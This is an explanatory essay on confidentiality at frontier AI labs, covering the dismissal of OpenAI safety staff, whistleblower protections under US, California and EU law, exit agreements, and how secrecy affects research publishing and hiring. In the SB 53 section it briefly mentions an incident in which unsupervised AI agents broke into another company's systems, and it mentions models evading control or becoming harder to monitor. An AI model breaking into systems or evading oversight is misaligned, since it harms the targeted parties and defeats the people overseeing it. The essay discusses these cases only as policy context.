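The 2024 and 2026 cases are less alike than the two sides' accounts make them sound. In both, OpenAI said that staff had broken its rules on information, and the staff said they had followed the norms of the time and removed sensitive details.

| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why he or they dealt with outsiders | He wanted feedback on a document | It was part of Korbak's and Balesni's work; Wang's account involves no outsiders |
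| Sensitive details | He says he removed them | The letter says Balesni removed them, but makes no such claim for Korbak |
| What OpenAI cited, by their accounts | One line in the document, among other complaints | No specifics for Korbak, too much outside contact for Balesni, an executive's email for Wang |
| Earlier warning | A formal one, over his security memo | The letter mentions none; OpenAI alleges repeated violations |
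| OpenAI's public response | Brief denials after he had spoken out | A statement on the day the news broke, then a second one and a memo |

Korbak and Balesni have a stronger defence than Aschenbrenner for their contact with outsiders, because OpenAI had given them work that required it. Their defence of what they disclosed may be weaker. Aschenbrenner shared a single document, which anyone with a copy can judge. There are many more chances to disclose something confidential in months of calls and messages with evaluators and other outsiders, and the people involved may not remember everything they said.

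The 2024 case also weakens both sides' excuses. By 2026, everyone doing safety work at OpenAI could have known that the company had dismissed a colleague for sharing a document with outside researchers, so staff could no longer safely rely on "everyone does it". But OpenAI had also had more than two years to notice that its safety staff and its investigators disagreed about what the rules allowed. It then appointed a contact for METR while, if the letter is right, the rules for that work were unfinished.

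## Speech that companies may not forbid

Suppose Ana learns that her lab's monitoring system was off during a large training run, and that her managers told an outside evaluator it was on. Her confidentiality agreement covers both facts, but the law still protects her if she reports them to certain people. Lawyers call such reports protected disclosures. Whom she may tell depends on whether she thinks the lab has broken a law, misled investors or put the public in danger, and sometimes on her job.

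### Trade secrets, securities and working conditions

The Defend Trade Secrets Act limits the rights it gives companies. Under its immunity clause, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity.

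Ana could therefore show the monitoring logs to a lawyer if she suspected that her managers' statement was illegal. The immunity wouldn't help her if she only thought the statement was wrong, or if she broke into a folder to get the logs. The immunity provision mentions only trade-secret law, so her position is less certain if the lab sues her for breach of contract. Employers have to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer there to a policy on reporting violations. If they do neither, they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they didn't tell.

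SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from talking directly to the agency's staff about a possible violation of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement over such a conversation counts as impeding. If a lab told investors that it monitored every training run but did not, an employee who knew this might have a violation to report.

The rule also applies to private companies. Calitri's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* describes a $225,000 penalty against Monolith Resources in 2023. Monolith's exit agreements let former staff complain to agencies but made them give up any reward for doing so. In May 2026, the shoe retailer Foot Locker paid $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement, over a similar clause, although the SEC knew of no case in which the company had enforced it. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026)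 notes that this was the first such settlement since January 2025. The agency therefore seems to be enforcing the rule less often, and the penalties are far too small to worry a frontier lab.

Labour law lets staff speak to the widest range of people, but about fewer subjects. *Concerted Activity*, a page by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), says staff may join with co-workers to take workplace problems to their employer, a government agency or the media. An NLRB flyer adds "any other person" to that list. Only non-supervisory employees have this right, whether or not they have a union (Thompson Coburn, 2026), so many research managers don't.

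The complaint also has to be about working conditions. In a case that the NLRB (2026) summarised in April, an employee was fired after emailing an outside organisation to complain that a planned mural was offensive. The board found the dismissal lawful because the email was not for the "mutual aid and protection" of employees. A researcher who tells a reporter that a model endangers the public could lose for the same reason. Researchers who complain together about exhausting hours before a launch would have a much better case, provided they leave out company secrets. Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* describes a social media post about working conditions that the board's lawyers thought had lost its protection because it linked to confidential business discussions.

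The board also currently treats overly broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms in severance agreements as unlawful. That may change, because its general counsel asked it in August 2026 to overturn the precedent, according to Benesch.

### California's SB 53 and the EU rules

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. It doesn't cover many of the dangers AI researchers worry about, because creating them isn't illegal. SB 53, which the state adopted in September 2025, covers some of these dangers. Under the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not stop or punish a "covered employee" who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, her managers, or a covered colleague with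 authority to investigate or correct the problem.

A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this definition could cover much of a lab's staff, even everyone in information security, or only part of the safety team. Contractors are not covered. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group.

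The definition of catastrophic risk, also on FindLaw, requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI points out that the risk of a cyberattack doesn't count if a person directs the model to carry it out, however large it is.

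OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how hard the test is to apply. The test covers the kind of conduct involved, in which unsupervised agents break into another company's systems. But an employee who foresaw the break-in would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says it is unclear whether current law would have protected someone who warned the government beforehand.

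It may be easier to report that a company broke SB 53 itself, which any employee can do. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them, and a developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If Ana's lab had falsely claimed in public that it monitored every run to guard against catastrophe, she could report that claim without having to predict a catastrophe.

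SB 53 also shifts the burden of proof to the company once a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state can fine a company only $10,000 per violation, though the employee can sue for damages. These rules may not bind every lab. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have trained models with enough computing power to be covered.

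The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, according to *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit founded in Berlin. The directive protects many more people than California's SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and relatives. LawAI regrets that California left relatives out, since couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI and an employer could punish one for what the other reported.

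| Rule | Permitted listeners | Subject | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Government officials, lawyers, courts under seal | A suspected violation of law | Anyone, including contractors |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | A possible violation of securities law | Anyone |
| US labour law | Co-workers, agencies, the press and others | Pay and working conditions, usually as a group | Non-supervisory employees |
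| California's general law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | A violation of law, including SB 53 | Employees |
| SB 53's catastrophic-risk rule | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for such risks |
| EU directive | The company and public authorities; the public as a last resort | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | Employees, contractors, applicants and others |

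### Journalists, friends and outside evaluators

The American rules in the table protect what employees tell the press only when it concerns working conditions, so none of them protects an employee who tells a journalist that a model is dangerous. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent.

European staff have a little more freedom to speak publicly. The EU appendix to OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy lists three situations in which the law may protect an employee who goes to the media or civil society groups: she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time; she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest; or she reasonably believes that the authorities would expose her to retaliation or that someone may destroy the evidence. DeepMind's London staff are outside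 the EU, but British law also protects going public as a last resort, under strict conditions.

Legal protections for talking about work almost never cover conversations with a friend. Under California's labour code, however, employers may not forbid staff to disclose their pay or working conditions, as long as they don't reveal trade secrets. Ana, who works at a California lab, can therefore tell her friend Ben what she earns and that her team works most weekends, but not why a training run failed.

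No rule in the table names outside evaluators as recipients either. An evaluator who works for a US government agency is an official, so the immunity for trade secrets could apply, but METR and Apollo Research are private organisations. An employee could argue that she was reaching the government "indirectly" through them, which the trade-secret clause allows. The disclosure would still have to be confidential and solely about a suspected violation of law. SB 53 does not protect evaluators who make reports themselves.

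A company can promise evaluators access without giving its own staff any right to talk to those evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in late September that committed companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Two days later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, its contact for METR, along with Balesni and Wang.

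AIWI offers a partial alternative called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. It has the same limit as Ana's hypothetical question to a professor, because an expert who can't see the evidence can't say whether her lab has a problem.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that April, refused to sign and expected to lose his vested equity (shares he had already earned), which made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

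The agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed, so those who signed couldn't warn colleagues what to expect. On 17 May the news site Vox published the terms. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and Sam Altman posted the next day that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former staff that it had never cancelled any, promised to remove the clause from its standard exit agreement, and said it would release people who had signed, unless the company had made the same promise to them in return.

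Altman apologised and said he hadn't known that the agreements let OpenAI take back equity. Vox then reported evidence that he and other senior leaders had approved those terms. By one estimate, more than 500 people may have signed the agreements, but AIWI found only five who had publicly confirmed that they were released from them. OpenAI's statement that it never took anyone's shares is a weak defence, because the threat worked as long as people believed it.

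Kokotajlo kept his right to criticise OpenAI but had no right to reveal its secrets. He noted that the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined still applied.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally kept staff from warning regulators. OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded, but the Monolith case had already shown that this was no defence. Five senators wrote to Altman, and Senator Chuck Grassley later asked him how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. The SEC has not said whether it acted on the complaint.

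Anthropic had similar terms. After people began discussing them publicly that July, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them from its standard severance agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the old terms against people raising safety concerns.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

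- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested equity because of it.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

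The signatories accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous process before going public, once one existed. Until then, they thought staff should be free to tell the public.

The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. This is a serious objection to the letter's last principle. A sincere employee can be wrong about whether a danger is real or whether the company has ignored it, and the company can't make a published method secret again. Sometimes the trade secret is itself the danger, as with the technique reported in OpenAI's Astra model.

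An employee who knew of such a technique could reveal less by writing only that the next model will be harder to monitor. But the company could deny this, and readers could not tell who was right without seeing evidence that is often worth keeping secret.

The objection is much weaker when the listener is an official who has to keep the evidence confidential. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress had not passed by August 2026, would protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety, without SB 53's high threshold. Officials would still have to understand the report and be able to act on it. LawAI warns that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law. An employee who expects no one to read her report has a stronger argument for telling a journalist,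 but she would currently have no legal protection for doing so.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a longer version on 12 January 2026. The new version defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology "could pose a risk of harm" to customers, third parties or society. The person raising it does not have to foresee 50 casualties. Examples include breaches of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks) and inadequate safeguards against known misuse.

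OpenAI would like staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussions first. They can also go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee. This process is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI doesn't regard it as a formal investigation.

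A report of misconduct gets a fuller response. An investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a rule. Intentional violations of OpenAI's safety policies count as misconduct, so an employee who thinks a launch is reckless may be more likely to get an investigation if she can identify the policy it violates.

Under OpenAI's policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company beforehand. The policy's examples include the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline. This goes further than SB 53, which, in LawAI's reading, may not protect reports to members of Congress. Outside the EU appendix, though, the policy has no provision for talking to journalists and does not include evaluators among the outside authorities. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including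 media leaks", as misconduct that staff should report.

OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It wrote that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in a protected disclosure, because its technology has implications for US national security. That reason is convincing for a training method but less so for an internal argument about whether a product was ready, which a broad confidentiality agreement also covers.

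One safeguard seems weaker than before. The version OpenAI published in 2024 banned staff from trying to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The new version doesn't include this ban, although OpenAI says that it can't use the line's metadata to identify people and that it will respect requests for anonymity.

### AIWI's assessment and the other labs

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive from any frontier company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when it received the recommendations, so they may not have prompted the changes.

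AIWI also found gaps in the policy. It doesn't commit OpenAI to several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to officers and directors, though OpenAI may do them anyway. AIWI doubted that Compliance was independent of the legal department and executives, and found no way to appeal. Its most important criticism is that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable where no statute already protects the employee.

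AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern, even internally. It cites research that people who had reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, so this figure doesn't show that internal reports are riskier. According to the SEC's 2021 figures, three quarters of those who received its whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the problem inside the company. A better reason to see a lawyer early is that the US Supreme Court has ruled that the federal Dodd-Frank Act protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, not just to their employer.

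Before OpenAI revised its policy, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, surveyed companies about their policies. xAI answered that its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said theirs also covered credible safety concerns. The companies were describing their own policies, and some answers seem too favorable. OpenAI chose "Full – broadly protected" when asked about disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil society groups, but its note mentioned only government agencies.

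Anthropic said its agreements had no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI and Google said theirs limited only public disclosure, which is consistent with the non-disparagement clause that DeepMind's London staff have complained about. AIWI reports that the institute's January 2026 ratings gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 on this point and OpenAI and Google 7 each. Meta and xAI got zero because they hadn't publicly disclosed any such protection, though they may have some.

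As of June 2026, AIWI still listed OpenAI as the only one of six AI companies with a public whistleblowing policy. The others were Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. Anthropic had released a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not its full whistleblowing policy. Google counts its public code of conduct as a published policy, but AIWI wants to see the internal policies as well. When AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one of them, which The Information didn't name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

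Companies could publish these policies with little risk, since the procedure for reporting a danger contains no training methods. Staff might also learn from them. In AIWI's interviews, many current and former insiders didn't know or understand their own company's system, and one wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about it. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took the company's training on whistleblowing.

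## What secrecy costs in openness and recruiting

Most of what lab staff keep quiet about is ordinary research that would not interest a regulator, such as a training trick that worked or an experiment that failed for an instructive reason. At a university, they would try to publish it. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described the norms he thought science depends on, including that findings belong to everyone and that scientists should examine every claim critically before accepting it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), a study of the gap in computing power between universities and companies, credits academic machine learning with a relatively strong record of openness, based partly on how often researchers share their code.

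### What a researcher loses by keeping quiet

Credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever publishes it first. Suppose Ana works out in January that a longer warm-up fixes an unstable training run, her lab keeps this secret, and a university group publishes the same fix in October. The group gets the citations and the invitations to speak. Ana can't tell people she found it first, because that would confirm what her lab knows.

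A researcher whose work is kept secret also loses outside critics who might have told her she was wrong. Inside the lab, only colleagues cleared for the project can check her result, and they use the same code and data and often have the same boss. A large training run partly substitutes for outside critics, since it tests a method more harshly than most referees do. But it doesn't test claims about how safe a model is or how many jobs it will replace, so a lab can be wrong about those for years even if its models train well.

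When Ana looks for her next job, she will have less to show for her work. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimated how much one paper matters, using submissions to a leading AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which makes rejected submissions and referees' scores public as well as accepted papers. They studied about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, comparing those whose papers were accepted with those whose papers were rejected but who had similar scores and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. Students and postdocs whose papers were accepted also became 10 points more likely to join one of the conference's corporate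 sponsors within three years.

The six firms include Alphabet and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and accepted authors may have differed from rejected ones in ways the data don't show. Still, the result suggests that publishing a paper makes its author more visible to rival employers. A lab that doesn't let Ana publish makes it harder for rivals to recruit her, so the lab benefits from part of her loss. Former colleagues at other labs can vouch for her, but a junior researcher has few such colleagues.

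### What scientists charge for silence

If scientists value publishing, employers that allow it should be able to pay them less. This is hard to test, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom to publish. Suppose a strong biologist has three offers of $100,000 from firms that let her publish and one of $120,000 from a firm that doesn't. A weaker biologist has one offer of $60,000 with publishing and three of $72,000 without. Each would have to give up a sixth of the higher salary to publish. But the average offer with publishing is $90,000 and the average without it is $84,000, so anyone comparing the averages would conclude that firms pay extra to scientists who publish.

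In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by surveying postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers and comparing the offers each one received. He found that firms that let researchers pursue and publish their own work offered roughly a quarter less. The discount appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person, as in the invented example.

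Stern also considered one reason such firms might pay more. Scientists who publish may hear about other people's discoveries earlier, which makes them more productive, and their salaries may include a share of that gain. Since he found lower pay anyway, the biologists' taste for science may be worth even more than the discount suggests. However, the discount was for a package that included choosing their own research as well as publishing it, so we can't tell how much pay they gave up for publishing alone. The sample was also small, and the biologists were choosing jobs more than 20 years ago.

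Later surveys found that scientists differ greatly in how much they care about publishing. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. In a related study, *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from firms with different publishing policies. Some seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

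A secretive employer can therefore avoid paying much for silence by hiring people who don't mind it. It may find plenty of them. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary and resources. But in the 2014 study, candidates from top institutions and those who rated their own ability highly wanted more pay to give up publishing. Sauermann and Roach concluded in *The Price of Silence* that firms seeking top scientists were "unlikely to succeed without offering publishing opportunities". The candidates were answering hypothetical questions, though, and may care less about publishing when they have a real offer.

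### The evidence on AI researchers

No one seems to have done a version of Stern's study for AI researchers. The closest evidence is about their moves from universities to industry. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Over roughly the same period, the earnings needed to reach the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year, adjusted for inflation, while the academic equivalent rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

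Researchers who moved permanently to industry earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia, and published 65% fewer papers a year. If an employer that allows publishing can pay a quarter less, as Stern estimated, one that forbids it has to pay about a third more. The 63% difference is nearly twice that. The comparison is rough, because the higher pay also reflects what a company can earn from a researcher's work, and many of these researchers could still publish something.

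Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop in publishing. Five years after moving to a top firm, researchers were publishing about 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. They estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing as a result. They warn that the figure is too high if people write more papers than usual just before a move, hoping recruiters will notice.

Secrecy may not explain all of the missing papers. The researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' data took out over six times as many patents per year after moving, and patents are public documents. But patents are a poor substitute for papers for teaching other scientists, and a lab has little reason to patent a training trick that rivals could copy undetected. Some of the missing papers may also have been unnecessary. According to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of publishing practices in AI,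 authors in industry publish in fewer venues than academics, concentrate on prestigious ones and take longer to publish.

Most of this evidence also comes from before ChatGPT, when large companies still published a lot of their best work. It probably understates how much a researcher who joins a frontier lab today will have to keep private.

### Apple's change of policy

Apple used to ban its researchers from publishing. 9to5Mac (2015) reported that those who went to conferences presented no papers and didn't say who they worked for unless asked directly. Graham Taylor, a Canadian professor of machine learning, said that new AI staff weren't even allowed to update their LinkedIn profiles. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "the really strong people" didn't want to work somewhere so closed.

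Many researchers outside Apple also took its lack of papers as a sign, perhaps a misleading one, that its machine-learning research had not got very far, according to *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), a study based on interviews with researchers. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, said that companies that forbid staff to talk about their work "basically ruin their career", as quoted in Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*. LeCun was competing with Apple for the same people, which gave him a reason to say this to a reporter.

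In December 2016, Apple's director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced at a conference that the company's researchers would start publishing. Apple wanted to attract and keep talented people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). Its first paper appeared later that month and described a way to make synthetic images realistic enough to train image-recognition systems. In *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*, Reisinger (2016) noted that Apple still hadn't explained how it would decide what to keep secret.

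It is hard to know whether the new policy helped Apple hire, since it was also expanding its AI work and competing on pay. But Apple valued secrecy highly and still gave some of it up, so its managers presumably thought they were losing good candidates because of it.

### Departures from OpenAI and Meta

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about because the company had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policy, but for him they had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased and believed he had done much of what he came to OpenAI to do.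 He couldn't say which reason mattered most, and he still recommended OpenAI to most people considering a job there.

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in 2025. In a parting message, he complained that the team was becoming the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Unnamed insiders told Wired that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the team's research covers disruption as well as benefits. Cunningham now works at METR, and his staff page there lists research on measuring AI capabilities.

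Brundage worked on policy and Cunningham on economics, and neither was complaining about the protection of training methods. A rival lab can't train a better model by reading an unemployment forecast, so the case for guarding algorithmic secrets doesn't justify holding back research like theirs. A company may have other reasons to review such research, such as checking its accuracy or protecting customers' data, but outsiders have no cause to respect a fear of bad publicity.

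LeCun said in 2016 that publishing was required at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* reports that in 2025 Meta added another review before FAIR could publish, which upset some of its researchers. LeCun later left to start his own company. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* lists talk of restricting publications among his reasons, but also describes how Meta had pulled FAIR into work on its short-term product goals.

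These three people are well known and have options most researchers don't. People who care less about publishing, or can't afford to leave, don't publicly explain why they stayed, and no one hears from the candidates who never applied.

### Why closed labs still hire well

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, did not disclose the model's size, its data or how the company had trained it. The company has kept hiring top researchers since then, and so has Anthropic, which publishes a lot of safety research but few details of how it trains its models. Many of those who leave DeepMind go to Anthropic. On the face of it, Bengio and Sauermann and Roach were wrong about what top scientists would accept.

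The most obvious explanation is money. Schneier's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* says Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Few people would turn down an offer like that to keep publishing, and even ordinary pay at frontier labs is far higher than at universities.

Computing power also affects where researchers choose to work. A professor is free to publish the results of a huge training run but can't afford to do one. Many researchers who want to know how the largest models behave would give up the right to publish so they could run such experiments at a lab.

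When Bengio listed what candidates ask about, "Who are you going to be working with?" came first. In 2015 this put secretive employers at a disadvantage, because many of the best people worked where they could publish. Once enough of them have moved to closed labs, those labs have the advantage. Secrecy may even attract some candidates, since joining a lab is the only legitimate way to learn its secrets.

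Apple also had competitors that published openly. In 2016, a candidate who wanted to publish could turn Apple down and go to Google or Facebook, which had plenty of money and computing power. As the leading labs became more secretive, candidates had fewer such alternatives. A lab loses few recruits by being secretive if its competitors are too, but it could lose many if one of them started publishing openly and matched its pay. Labs that publish little still benefit from universities that publish a lot, because they can use students' papers to decide whom to hire. If universities published little too, recruiters would have much less evidence for judging candidates.

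Secrecy may still raise the salaries these labs have to pay, or keep away people who insist on publishing. Hiring totals can't show either effect, because they count only the people who joined.

### Recruiting through conversation

A candidate who can't read a lab's unpublished research has to judge the lab partly by talking to its staff. Companies sponsor conferences partly for this reason. If the people who met Apple's researchers in 2015 didn't know they worked for Apple, those researchers can't have helped much with recruiting.

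Staff who refuse to discuss unpublished training runs, as Ana does with Ben, can still tell a candidate most of what they need to know. Ana can explain how her team chooses projects, how much computing power a junior researcher can use without asking, and whether managers change their minds when someone disagrees. She can also be honest about publishing. A lab could help by telling candidates what share of papers it approved last year and how long the typical review took. Sharing those numbers would reveal no research methods, and it would let candidates judge before they sign how much secrecy they are agreeing to.

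A job interview is riskier because each side needs information from the other. The hiring lab wants evidence that Ben can do difficult research, but his best work is secret and belongs to his current employer. Ben wants to know what he would work on, which may be secret too.

Interview questions can reveal a lab's secrets. If an interviewer asks six candidates how they would stop a particular kind of training run from becoming unstable, and hires two, the other four will go elsewhere with a good idea of what the lab is stuck on. A lab can ask candidates to sign a confidentiality agreement, but it would have trouble proving that one of them had broken it.

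Building the interview around a published paper or an invented problem is safer. The interviewer can ask Ben to find the flaw in an experiment, or to plan the next one with a limited budget, and learn a good deal about his judgement without discussing either company's secrets. But Ben may have to accept the job before he knows what the project is. Some good candidates will refuse, and some who accept will dislike the work and leave, taking new secrets with them.

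### Sharing safety findings while guarding methods

A lab can be more open about some research than about the rest. Keeping a method for training cheaper models secret gives a lab an advantage over its rivals, but even the lab that discovers how models become dangerous benefits when its rivals know too. If a competitor's model causes a disaster, the victims may include people who never chose to use it, and governments and customers are unlikely to blame only that company. Safety claims also need outside critics more than methods do, because a lab has a motive to believe its own models are safe and may not find out otherwise until something goes wrong.

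Sharing safety research can also help a lab hire scientists who care a lot about publishing, without giving up much of its lead over competitors. On this argument, a lab should keep its training recipes secret and publish what it learns about deception, failed safeguards and ways to monitor models.

But many findings belong in both groups. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which RAND lists among its algorithmic insights. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The technique made models better at doing what people asked, which was the point of the safety research, and also made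 them much better products.

People can reasonably disagree about whether it was right to publish the technique. Publishing it let every lab train models that follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. It also helped turn language models into a huge business and probably sped up the race to build stronger ones. "Safety" and "capability" both describe the technique accurately, so neither label settles whether to publish it. Someone has to estimate how much good and harm publication would do.

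For some findings, a lab can publish a warning without publishing the method. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, researchers could describe the problem and a test for it, and leave out the details that make the design efficient. That wouldn't have worked for training on human feedback, because other labs needed the method itself to get the safety benefit. A lab could instead share such a method privately with its rivals' safety teams, but the companies they work for would like to use it for other purposes too.

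Safety findings can also help people who want to do harm, for example by explaining how to get around a model's safeguards. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* notes that even academic labs may hesitate to release models that people could misuse. Delaying publication while companies fix the weakness deals with many of these cases, as it does for ordinary software flaws.

The company decides which findings count as sensitive, so a manager who dislikes a paper can call it a capability secret, and the researchers can't appeal to outsiders without revealing its contents. A lab could make this abuse harder by requiring anyone who wants to block a safety paper on competitive grounds to write down what a rival could build with it, and by letting someone outside the product teams judge the answer.
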